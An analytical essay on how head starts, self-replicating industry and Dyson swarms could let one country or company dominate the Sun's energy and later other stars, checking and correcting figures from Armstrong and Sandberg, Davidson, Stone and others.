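A short formula gives the value of a head start. If two countries send identical seeds into space, each industry doubles in a time *T*, and the leader starts a time *L* before its rival, the lasting ratio between them is

2^(*L*/*T*).

A one-year head start gives the following results.

| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with rival's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
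| 2 years | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

To hold 99%, the leader needs a head start of about 6.6 doublings, which takes about 6.6 years if industry doubles yearly and 6.6 months if it doubles monthly.

Accelerating growth favours the leader because, in the hyperbolic model, the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one after a fixed delay. Davidson calculates that a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubled every two years, those 14 years would contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

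The rival can make up for a late start by sending a larger seed. If its seed is *s* times the size of the leader's, the ratio falls to 2^(*L*/*T*)/*s*. With yearly doubling, a rival that starts a year late needs a seed twice as large to draw level. If the leader sent 100 tonnes, the rival would have to send 200 tonnes, which a rich country could probably manage. With monthly doubling, it would have to send 409,600 tonnes.

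Copying can shrink the lead by letting the rival start sooner. Suppose a rival would take a year to invent the machines but can copy them in three months. With monthly doubling, the ratio falls from 4,096 to 1 to 8 to 1. If the follower can also copy a better design, it may double faster than the leader. A follower that starts *L* late and doubles in *T*₂, against the leader's *T*₁, draws level after a further

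*L* × *T*₂ / (*T*₁ − *T*₂).

If a leader doubles every year, a rival that starts a year later but doubles every nine months would catch up three years after it starts. This would happen only if the best resources were still available and the leader kept using its older machines.

Limits on resources can help the rival catch up or leave it permanently behind, depending on how the resources are divided. If each country has its own reserved half of the solar system, the leader fills its half first and stops growing, and the rival catches up. If everything is open to whoever arrives first, growth stops for both when the resources run out, and the leader keeps the share it had at that moment. A leader far enough ahead takes everything. If filling the available space requires growing a billionfold, which takes about 30 doublings, a leader that doubles every month could fill it in two and a half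 years, before a rival three years behind had started.

Whether the division is proportional or winner-takes-all therefore depends largely on timing. Countries that start together will end up with shares close to their shares of the seeds sent. If one country starts several doublings ahead and nobody reserves anything for latecomers, it will take nearly everything, even with no advantage in cost or technology. But rivals that can build the machines have a strong reason to start promptly, so a gap of several doublings would probably come from a difference in ability or from secrecy.

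### One company against everyone

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research. It might extend that monopoly by buying up most AI chips, lobbying the government or sabotaging competitors. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all the world's high-quality mental work.

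It would still need factories and machines. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy most of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital, so it would have to build its own. In Davidson's example, machinery doubles every month, and an initial $1 trillion of it overtakes everyone else's in nine months, as long as nobody else obtains comparable AI in the meantime.

Davidson says those assumptions are generous. He expects a doubling time of a year soon after AGI arrives, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to less than $1.7 trillion in nine months. If the company started with $250 billion and doubled it every month for six months, it would have $16 trillion, only 4% of what everyone else has. The threshold may be lower than $400 trillion, since much existing capital wouldn't help much in making robots, but the company would still need either faster machines or a longer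 monopoly.

After publishing the analysis, Davidson decided that the nine months should begin later, once AI has finished a burst of rapid improvement to its own software, by which time it might design much better robots. He now thinks the company's chances are better than he first estimated. A company also has an advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But it would need workers, land and materials from places where governments could tax it or take it over, and its own government would have urgent security reasons to step in long before the company owned half the world's machines.

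### Whether Earth settles it first

Davidson guesses that the economy on Earth could grow enough for superexponential growth to give one country a decisive lead before anyone needed to expand into space. The hyperbolic model supports this guess. When the economy that started at 60 reaches 99% of the total, the two economies together have grown about 120-fold. If energy use grew in proportion, it would rise only slightly more than the hundredfold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse think could come from sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts.

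Industry in space would also start from a small base. Stone and colleagues put today's space industry at about 0.6% of the world economy, and most of that is services such as communications and navigation. Space industry could grow faster than industry on Earth because some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does. But even if all of today's space industry could expand the way factories can, and doubled every year while Earth's economy doubled every two, it would take about 15 years to overtake Earth's economy, which would have grown about 165-fold by then.

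If one country did win on Earth, its share of space would mainly make the victory last. Having most of the world's output would not by itself let it command everyone else. Davidson and MacAskill discuss how a country with twice a rival's output could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Russia's nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dominating it.

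Space matters more if no country wins on Earth. Technology might spread quickly enough to keep the leading economies level, or growth might stay exponential and preserve their shares. A country that was falling behind could then put an unusually large part of its output into space and try to start several doublings ahead. How long the result would take is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) challenges the common assumption that Dyson swarms would follow within a few years of automated AI research. The longer that step takes, the more time rivals have to copy the machines and send their own.

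## Turning Mercury into solar collectors and sending probes to other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a 31-year schedule for building a Dyson swarm, which would use up the planet Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated that the finished swarm would need about six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. They were studying why nobody has seen aliens if expansion is this easy, but writers on power in space now rely on their numbers.

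Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, in which they work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, including self-replication, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. The method has had successes, such as Epoch AI's example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked examples that worked.

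### How the swarm pays for itself

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about three billion years of human energy use at today's rate. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes. Nobody could supply that energy in advance, but a swarm of solar collectors can supply it as the swarm grows, because each collector powers the mining of material for more.

Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

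- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the planet as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy throws material into space, probably from electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes on refining or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

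The finished swarm has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area is 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

When the writer George Dvorsky promoted a similar plan in 2012, the astronomer Phil Plait asked how long the collectors would take to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs* reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes estimated 120 trillion years for the earliest stage. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) pointed out that this calculation ignored the bootstrapping at the centre of the plan, in which energy from the first collectors is used to build more.

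The first cycle shows why the feedback is so strong. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9.2 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that is useful power, and a tenth of the useful power, about 300 megawatts, goes into launching material. Each kilogram needs 9 megajoules to escape Mercury, so the launchers can send up 34 kilograms a second. Half of this material becomes collectors, adding 4.3 square metres a second. After five years, the original square kilometre has powered the launch of enough material for about 680 more.

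If each unit of area supplies *r* units a year, and new collectors start work after a delay of *D* years, the swarm settles into exponential growth at a rate *g*, where

*g* e^(*gD*) = *r*.

With *r* = 137 and *D* = 5, *g* is about 0.99 a year, so the swarm doubles about every eight months. This simple version takes a few years longer than the paper's 31 years and 85 days, partly because it ignores how Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. It still matches the paper's pattern, with about 98% of the mining happening in the last four years.

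Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so the total time depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time to build the whole swarm | Time to go from 0.1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 10 months |
| 8 months | 37 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 55 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 110 years | 20 years |
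| 6 years | 330 years | 60 years |

The 37 years in the third row include the wait for the last collectors to start work. The last row shows present conditions, since *The industrial explosion* reports that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Machines, chips and waste heat

The plan allows energy for refining, although some critics say it leaves this out. Nine-tenths of the energy supply is available for refining and other work besides launching. That comes to about 160 megajoules per kilogram of finished collector, or 180 with launching included. NASA's proposed lunar factory, running on 1.7 megawatts, would have used about 540 megajoules per kilogram of machinery. If collectors needed that much, the doubling time would rise only from eight months to about ten.

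The missing machinery is a bigger problem. At 34 kilograms a second, the project has to dig up and launch a million tonnes of rock a year from the first day, and turn half of it into collectors. NASA's design needed 100 tonnes of equipment to make 100 tonnes of products a year. At that ratio, the first square kilometre of panels would need half a million tonnes of mines, refineries and workshops, which would have to double along with the collectors. Sheets of iron are easier to make than robots, so the true figure may be much lower. But if the machinery takes two years to double, the swarm does too, and the project takes about 110 years.

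Mercury has plenty of iron for the mirrors, but electronics might be harder to supply. If each collector covered a square kilometre and carried ten grams of chips, the swarm would need about 420 billion tonnes of chips, so they would have to be made in space. Mercury is also hard to reach and land on, so *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes making the collectors on Mars instead. It estimates that a collector at Mars's distance from the Sun would need 23 times the area to catch as much energy as one at Mercury's distance, but the planets' average distances give a figure of about 15.

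The most damaging objection to the schedule is heat. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that a planet can shed energy only by radiating it, at a rate

*P* = σ*AT*⁴,

where *A* is its surface area, *T* its temperature and σ a constant of nature. To radiate the Sun's whole output, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K. The paper's plan never uses that much, because most of the collectors are still under construction when the last rock leaves. Even so, the final year of mining would take nearly 10²⁴ watts and heat the surface to roughly 20,000 K, more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. The launchers would have boiled away long before.

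If machines could work at 2,000 K, around the melting point of iron and rock, the surface could radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat. thequantummilkman assumes that half the energy goes into lifting material and half becomes heat, in which case dismantling the planet would take about 850 years. At 4,000 K, which only the most heat-resistant known material could survive, it would take 53 years. The paper assumes that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If the other nine-tenths all became heat on the surface, both times would be nine times as long.

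Heat rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years by this method, but the delay wouldn't protect a rival who was relying on it. The project would reach the 2,000 K limit after about two decades, and by then its owner would have over three million times as much power as humanity uses today.

The owner might not need the rest of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg say the most likely collector is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Without the struts, a film covering the whole area would use about 0.1% of the planet. thequantummilkman also suggests lighter collectors, or mining asteroids, which have far more surface area per unit of mass through which to lose heat.

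### How fast the loop could run

Critics who expect advanced robots say five years is far too long to build a collector and put it in place. In the simple model, cutting this delay to one year shortens the doubling time to about ten weeks and completes the swarm in 11 years. Cutting the delay to a month completes the swarm in less than two years. These times assume the mines and launchers can keep up with the energy supply and the planet stays cool enough to work on.

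Sandberg defended fast construction in *The Annihilation Score as Satirical Sociology* (2016), a page of his blog that opens with a novel review. He calculates that even a planet as hard to dismantle as Earth could be turned into a swarm of solar collectors in 78 days if energy were the only limit. He says the paper's schedule was slower because it deliberately assumed slow transport. Moving material as far as Earth is from the Sun takes about a year.

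He also tries a rule based on living things and machines, in which the time to make a copy rises with the fourth root of mass. Bacteria-sized replicators would finish in 32 hours if they had unlimited energy, while 100-tonne ones would take 378 years. Under this rule, a 100-tonne replicator, the size of NASA's lunar seed, takes 5.6 years to copy itself, whereas the NASA team assumed one working year.

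A third estimate, of 250 years, assumes the swarm grows at the 2% a year typical of human economies. But his formula gives about 2,400 years at that rate, so he seems to have lost a factor of ten.

All these totals are calculated from growth rates that are judgements. Epoch AI says almost nobody has estimated how long a given population of AI workers would take to develop such technology, and it knows of only one public attempt, by Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. A swarm would also need mines, launchers and chip factories that doubled as quickly. Until someone builds those, a few decades is a reasonable guess for a mature robotic industry, but a few years and a few centuries are both possible.

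### Six hours to launch

Armstrong and Sandberg describe sending probes to other galaxies once the swarm is finished. Each probe carries a replicator that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else from local material. They put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its AI and arms.

This number comes from biology, where the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into oaks. The data for an AI and its blueprints might fit into a few grams. But the replicator would have to work on a bare asteroid, without an acorn's soil and air, and do the same job as NASA's lunar factory with a three-millionth of the mass. The paper's upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a probe that would take 500 years to copy itself.

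Launching can be left to huge fixed machines that draw on the swarm, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers. Nobody is waiting at the other end to catch the probe, so it has to carry its own brakes. To lose a speed Δ*v*, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed *u* has to shrink from a mass *m*₀ to *m*₁, where

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

and *c* is the speed of light. For a nuclear fission rocket, the authors put *u* at about 4% of light speed. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a million tonnes of rocket for every tonne that arrives, so 30 grams of replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

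The paper repeats the calculation for fusion, for antimatter, and for a probe with almost no braking fuel. The last design works only for very distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the matter around it. Expansion also limits how many galaxies a probe can reach, since the most distant ones are receding too fast to catch.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No braking rocket |
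|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies in reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Launch time | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

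The launch times are based on the swarm delivering a third of the Sun's output and the launchers using half of that. They account only for energy and exclude the construction of the launchers. Even an electromagnetic gun as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at more than 9,000 times Earth's gravity to reach half the speed of light.

The fission rocket proposed in "Eternity in Six Hours" fails at the size the paper gives it. The rocket burns its own structure until only 30 grams remain, but a bare lump of uranium-235 must weigh roughly 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. If 50 kilograms had to survive to the end, each probe would weigh about 50,000 tonnes at launch instead of 35, and sending two to each galaxy would take a month instead of half an hour. The paper estimates that Mercury holds about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium, but less than 1%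 of natural uranium is the uranium-235 that the rocket burns. Mercury's uranium-235 would be only about three times what the 35-tonne probes need, and far too little for the heavier ones.

Dust is a greater danger to the fastest probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's frontal area and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is

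*R* = e^(*dA*ρ).

For a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre, *Eternity in Six Hours* calculates that about 31 probes are needed per galaxy and rounds this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion for the most distant galaxies. Increasing the frontal area has the same effect. A 35-tonne uranium probe only one square centimetre across would be a rod 18 kilometres long. A more practical shape would need shielding, which the paper mentions but doesn't design. Dust is thicker inside galaxies, and Centauri Dreams' *Dust and Fast Missions* (2010) reports that some scientists think it could stop probes travelling at even a tenth of light speed.

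Armstrong and Sandberg rightly name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. Their broader conclusion is more robust. If a probe can survive the trip, sending it takes little energy compared with a star's output, even with replicators 17 million times heavier than the ones they prefer.

We see no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence against the paper's claim that travel between galaxies is feasible. By the paper's estimate, civilisations in over two million galaxies could have reached us at half the speed of light if they had set out two billion years ago. Either no such civilisations existed, or none wanted to make the journey, or it is harder than calculated.

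### The race to other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that interstellar missions could follow soon after the first industry in space and would favour whoever goes first. At 99% of light speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. Launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at that speed would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. Nothing travels faster than light, so a rival who starts late might be unable to intercept them.

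In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson agrees that arriving first could capture whole galaxies, but shows that launching first doesn't guarantee arriving first. Suppose one group sends probes at 50% of light speed and another sends them at 51%. The faster probes reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier, so they would still arrive first if the slower ones had launched a millennium before them.

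The distance at which a faster rival catches up follows from the two speeds. If the leader travels at *v*₁ and starts *L* years early, and the rival travels at *v*₂, both as fractions of light speed, the rival overtakes after

*L* / (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) light years.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Where a rival ten years behind overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 13 light years |
| 80% | 99% | 42 light years |
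| 50% | 51% | 255 light years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 light years |

A ten-year lead could therefore secure the nearest stars. But a faster rival could still reach most of the Milky Way first, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, so a leader travelling at 99% of light speed would need a 25,000-year head start to be sure of arriving before any possible rival.

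Olson concludes that a group that wants the universe for its own cause must launch and then ensure that nobody on Earth ever launches anything faster. This would give it a reason to attack competitors before the launch, or even to destroy everyone left behind. He expects the competing groups to be small and secretive, because any plan for the universe will have more opponents than supporters. This is speculation about motives, and secrecy would be difficult because even if a few zealots inside a company managed to hide a probe, they could hardly hide the swarm of solar collectors needed to launch it.

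Stone thinks the contest for the Sun comes before other contests in space and decides the later ones. The owner of even a small part of a Dyson swarm could launch more and faster probes than anyone else, and could use the same energy to stop others from leaving. A rival who went straight for Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away, would need either rockets, which might take a century, or lasers to push the craft and then slow it down. Whoever controlled the Sun could block the lasers, and without them the craft would fly past its target.

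The arithmetic mostly supports him. A swarm only one-thousandth finished could power the paper's fusion launch in about eight months. But a rival wouldn't need a swarm to send a slow probe. Stopping from 10% of light speed takes much less fuel than stopping from 50%, so a fission probe that ends its journey at 50 kilograms would weigh only about 600 kilograms at launch. Getting it up to speed would take roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours, which a much larger economy on Earth could easily supply.

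That probe would reach Alpha Centauri in 44 years. A swarm owner whose probes travelled at half the speed of light could leave 35 years later and arrive at the same time, and the paper's schedule for building the whole swarm is close to that long. A rival who left early would keep the nearest star only if the swarm took more than 35 years to build or its owner didn't pursue. The swarm owner would easily reach more distant stars first.

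A single actor that controlled the Sun's energy would probably get most of the other stars too. If several countries shared that energy, all of them could launch probes, and the outcome would depend on small differences in speed and timing.

### Taking a star from its owner

Arriving first brings lasting ownership only if later arrivals can't take the place by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that defenders of star systems would have the advantage. Distance gives anyone in another system little reason to attack and means that an attack would take a lot of resources. A defender could also surround its star with dust. A milligram of dust would hit a ship travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. They say they know of no standard analysis of the question, and that popular accounts often assume the opposite.

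Conquest looks very hard. An invading ship has to brake, and its exhaust would point towards the defenders, making surprise difficult. If it braked from half the speed of light using the paper's fission rocket, landing 100 tonnes of equipment would take 100 million tonnes at launch. The defenders would have a star's worth of local industry to use against it. Missiles don't need to brake, but they give some warning. The flash from launching one at 90% of light speed from 100 light years away would arrive 11 years before the missile, and a small push would be enough to make it miss.

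A laser could destroy a target without warning. It works badly against a target that moves at random, because the attacker sees where the target was years ago and the beam takes years more to get there. At a distance of ten light years, an unpredicted drift of one metre per second would put a ship more than 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker aimed. A Dyson swarm is easier to hit because it has to stay around its star, whose movement is predictable.

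Suppose the attacker has a swarm like the paper's and turns all its power into laser light. From four light years away, lasers with mirrors 100 metres across could focus on patches about 1% as wide as the target swarm and sweep across the rest. Even if the collectors reflected 90% of the light, melting half-millimetre iron sheets across the entire swarm would take roughly four hours of the attacker's power. The thin films that would ease the heat problem on Mercury would last less than a minute.

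This estimate leaves out countermeasures and assumes near-perfect aim, but it suggests that a swarm would be hard to defend. The attacker still wouldn't control the system. If one-thousandth of the industry survived in hiding, it could regrow in ten doublings, or under seven years at eight months each. The attacker could keep burning new collectors without waiting to see the results, and the defender could fire back with its own hidden lasers. The result would resemble nuclear deterrence, since each side could ruin the other but not occupy its system.

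Stone guesses that the defender has an advantage of about five to one between established swarms, and perhaps as much as twenty to one. These ratios look too optimistic for a surprise attack with lasers, and they would not apply to a settlement that had just landed. If two rivals arrived a year apart with equal seeds and doubled every eight months, the first would be only 2.8 times as large as the second.

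### Holding it for billions of years

Even an owner safe from outsiders would struggle to govern across such distances. Sending a question to Alpha Centauri and getting an answer would take almost nine years, and the same exchange with Andromeda would take five million. Olson calculates that seven out of eight galaxies that fast probes could eventually reach would never be able to send a message back to the Milky Way. A government on Earth could not tax those galaxies, use their industry or threaten anyone with it. Launching probes towards them would determine whose descendants or machines lived there, but would add nothing to the government's power over rivals at home.

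The founders' control would then depend on what they put into the probes. In an interview with Sandberg, 80,000 Hours raised the possibility that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might want to settle some things for all their descendants before then.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that their plan would limit how far values drift. The economist Robin Hanson had described settlers hopping from star to star, with selection in each generation favouring the colonies that expanded fastest and cared least about what they left behind. If probes fly directly to their destinations, only two or three launches separate the founders from the most distant settlement, so this selection has little time to work.

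That answers Hanson's worry about selection during expansion, but it doesn't cover what happens after arrival. A settlement founded in a single step could still have billions of years of its own politics, and its values can change without any further launches.

Groups might also split off before or during the expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some to want to settle the universe for their own purposes and others to flee a dominant government. A few fast probes might be enough for a group to escape for good, because by the time the government learned which way they had gone, the expansion of the universe could have carried them out of range. To prevent this, the government could send "police probes" almost everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. Olson similarly concludes that people who want to leave the universe untouched would have to occupy it to keep everyone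 else out.

The defender's advantage makes it harder for the founders to keep control of their settlements. If distance protects a loyal settlement from foreign conquest, it also protects a rebellious one from the founders. A defence strong enough to make the first division of the stars permanent would therefore make every later breakaway permanent too. The founders could threaten to burn a rebellious settlement's collectors, but they would learn of the rebellion years late and could not easily install a loyal government.

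AI might provide a way round this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could verifiably bind their automated armies to a treaty, or build "treaty bots" that enforced an agreement on both sides. Such commitments could last indefinitely, even if everyone involved came to regret them. Similarly, every space probe could carry an enforcer that held the new settlement to the founders' terms without orders from home.

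Copying such a system accurately would be relatively easy, since each settlement could keep many copies and compare them to correct random errors. It would be harder to make the enforcer grow as fast as the industry it policed and resist people or AI systems with millions of years to look for a weakness. The ability to learn could help it handle threats its designers had never imagined, but could also lead it to depart from the terms it was meant to enforce.

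Even if only one settlement in a million escaped its enforcer, a galaxy with 100 billion settled stars would have 100,000 independent settlements. Loyal neighbours might contain them, so the founders could still keep most of the galaxy. A flaw in the original design would be much worse, because every settlement would share it and most would be too far away to receive a correction.

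## A mining company comes to own most of the Sun's usable energy

Stone describes how a company could come to collect a large share of the Sun's energy through ordinary business, without taking a planet apart. In his story, highly capable AI arrives in 2030 and leads to much better robots. Countries build bases on the Moon, and the American view that companies may mine and sell space resources wins out. One or two firms come to dominate a new asteroid mining industry. One of them starts making solar collectors from asteroid material to power its own mines. The extra power lets it mine more and build more collectors, and because it has a lead of about five years, no one else can catch up. Stone thinks the owners could then decide humanity's long-term future.

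### From a mine to a swarm

The robots would have to work without waiting for instructions. If an asteroid is as far from the Sun as Earth is, but on the opposite side, a radio signal takes 17 minutes each way. AstroForge, an American asteroid mining start-up, plans a flight in 2027 that would receive no commands from the ground after leaving its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). No company has mined an asteroid yet, but AstroForge also hopes to make the first commercial rendezvous with one in 2027.

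The law is a smaller obstacle. The United States already lets companies keep what they mine in space, and the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for space activity, support the same view. Stone adds that probes already collect solar power in orbit around the Sun, and that few people objected when Japan and the United States kept the asteroid samples they brought back. But those samples weighed about 5 grams and 120 grams, and governments might be more concerned about a company taking a trillion tonnes.

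It is less clear why one or two firms would dominate. Astronomers know of more than a million asteroids, so nobody could easily corner the supply. A firm would more likely dominate by owning the rockets, refineries and fuel depots that every other miner needed. SpaceX's position in the launch market shows that this can happen, and *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) compares the company to the East India Company, which ruled much of India. But rivals are still entering the market. Cowboy Space plans to launch 20,000 AI data centres on its own rocket, which should first fly in late 2028, according to *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026).

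The weakest step in this scenario is from mining to building a swarm. AstroForge says one asteroid could supply Earth with platinum and similar metals for 200 years. If so, a company could satisfy its whole market from that asteroid and would have no commercial reason to keep doubling its power supply. It would need another use for the energy. AI is the obvious one, since Forethought finds that the main case for putting data centres in space is cheaper energy. Even then, the owners would have to reinvest nearly all their profits for decades.

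### How far the asteroids would go

Stone says asteroids contain more than enough material for a full swarm. Whether they do depends on how thin the collectors are. Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?*, calculates that a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, one millimetre thick and as dense as water, would need 150 times the mass of the main asteroid belt. The belt could supply such a shell only if its radius were at most 9% of Earth's distance from the Sun, where it would reach about 1,000 K.

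Blain thinks a collector could never be thinner than a hundredth of a millimetre. At that thickness, a complete shell at Earth's distance would still take as much material as one and a half asteroid belts. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) gives another limit on thinness. Sunlight pushes on a collector, and if the collector weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square metre, the push is stronger than the Sun's gravity. Blain's thinnest collector would weigh about 10 grams per square metre, so it could stay in orbit.

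Taking most of the Sun's energy would therefore use up most of the asteroids even with extremely thin collectors, but a company could collect an overwhelming amount of energy with far less material. Eros, one of the largest asteroids that come near Earth, weighs about 6.7 trillion tonnes. If the company turned all of it into collectors weighing a kilogram per square metre, they would catch about 9 × 10¹⁸ watts at Earth's distance from the Sun, which is 50 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If only a tenth of the rock were suitable, the collectors would still catch five times as much sunlight as Earth does.

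Asteroids also avoid the heat problem that slows the Mercury plan, because the work is spread over many small bodies. Distance is a bigger difficulty. Stone suspects that advanced robots could turn asteroid rock into collectors in days or weeks, but moving material from the middle of the main belt to Earth's distance from the Sun takes about 15 months by the path that needs the least energy. A company that wanted to move quickly would start with nearby asteroids, or leave its collectors in the belt and accept sunlight about a seventh as strong as at Earth's distance.

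### How large the lead becomes

Stone expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build, though he calls this range a subjective opinion. If construction starts with one square kilometre of collectors, the range implies that their total area doubles roughly every 4 to 13 months. Stone adapted Armstrong and Sandberg's model by replacing Mercury with asteroids, accounting for refining and varying each collector's build time. He has not published his model, partly because he worries about showing people that swarms are easier to build than they thought.

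He estimates that the leader's collector area would be 80 times its starting size after four years and 150 times after five. If the leader spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up, and one starting five years later would need $75 billion. He estimates that the leader would have about five times its rival's energy after 36 years, near the end of construction.

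These figures don't fit together well. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every seven or eight months, and at that pace the area would be about 240 times its starting size after five years, not 150. With a doubling time of eight months, a fivefold lead takes a head start of about 19 months. The five-year head start in Stone's story would give a lead of about 180 to one.

The $40 billion is also only about five years of NASA's spending on Artemis. Stone offers the $500 million only as an example, and it is probably too low. At the current price of $1 million per kilogram, it would cover the delivery of just half a tonne to the Moon. Delivering a seed as heavy as NASA's 100-tonne factory would cost $100 billion, and a rival four years behind would then have to spend $8 trillion. The more a seed costs, the harder it is for rivals to catch up, but also the harder it is for a company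 to start. Few companies could afford to send an expensive seed, and their governments would certainly notice.

Stone is wrong that even 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 2.2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth and 20 billion times human energy use. His figure would match human use only if the collectors turned 3.5% of their sunlight into useful power, much less than ordinary solar panels do. He is right, however, that a company with 0.1% of a swarm would have done over 80% of the work, measured in time, because it would have completed 45 of the 55 doublings.

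### Building in front of a rival

Stone doubts that several companies with collectors could share the Sun peacefully. Collectors nearer the Sun block light from those behind them, so each company might try to build inside the others' orbits. This race inward would end at the distance where collectors melted or became too costly to cool, and the company with the best heat-resistant design might win.

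*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for how much light a swarm blocks. If the collectors have a total area *A*, orbit at a distance *R* from the Sun and follow random paths, they catch a share

1 − e^(−*A*/4π*R*²).

Collectors with just enough area to surround the Sun once would catch only 63% of its light, because many would shade one another. A company would need about 0.7 times that area to take half the light from everyone further out, and 2.3 times that area to take 90%.

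Shading rivals does little until a company catches a large share of the Sun's light. If it catches 0.1% of the light, its rivals lose about 0.1% of theirs. It also can't concentrate the shade on one rival, because collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster. At a tenth of Earth's distance they orbit every 12 days, and their shadows sweep across everything behind them.

Blocking the Sun's light by surrounding it at a tenth of Earth's distance takes only a hundredth of the area needed at Earth's distance. But a flat black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides gets much hotter there.

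| Distance from the Sun | Panel temperature | Area needed to surround the Sun, compared with Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's | 58°C | 100% |
| Mercury's | about 260°C | 15% |
| A tenth of Earth's | about 770°C | 1% |

Ordinary silicon cells produce almost nothing at 260°C. Mirrors would stay cooler and could send the light to generators further out. Plain foil that only had to block light could go closer still. Foil of Blain's minimum thickness, placed at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, could block half the Sun's light using only about 1% of the asteroid belt. A company could therefore ruin its rivals with much less material than it would need to replace them. But this would also halve the light reaching Earth, unless the company left a gap in the plane of Earth's orbit.

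### Computing power

Computing is the most promising way to turn energy in space into power over people on Earth, because the company can run AI next to its collectors and send only the results to Earth. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth, so computers spread around the Sun would be more useful for research and planning than for directing a battle.

Cooling the computers looks manageable. A radiator at 77°C sheds about 1,700 watts per square metre from its two faces, so one square metre of radiator could serve about five square metres of solar panels. Running the chips hotter would save weight. Elon Musk has suggested raising their absolute temperature by 20%, which would halve the radiator area needed, but the World Economic Forum (2026) points out that today's chips wouldn't survive the extra 50–70°C.

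Making enough chips would be much harder. If the collectors made from Eros turned a fifth of their sunlight into electricity, they could power nearly two quadrillion AI chips at a kilowatt each. Until the company could make chips in space, chipmakers on Earth would decide how much of its energy it could use for computing.

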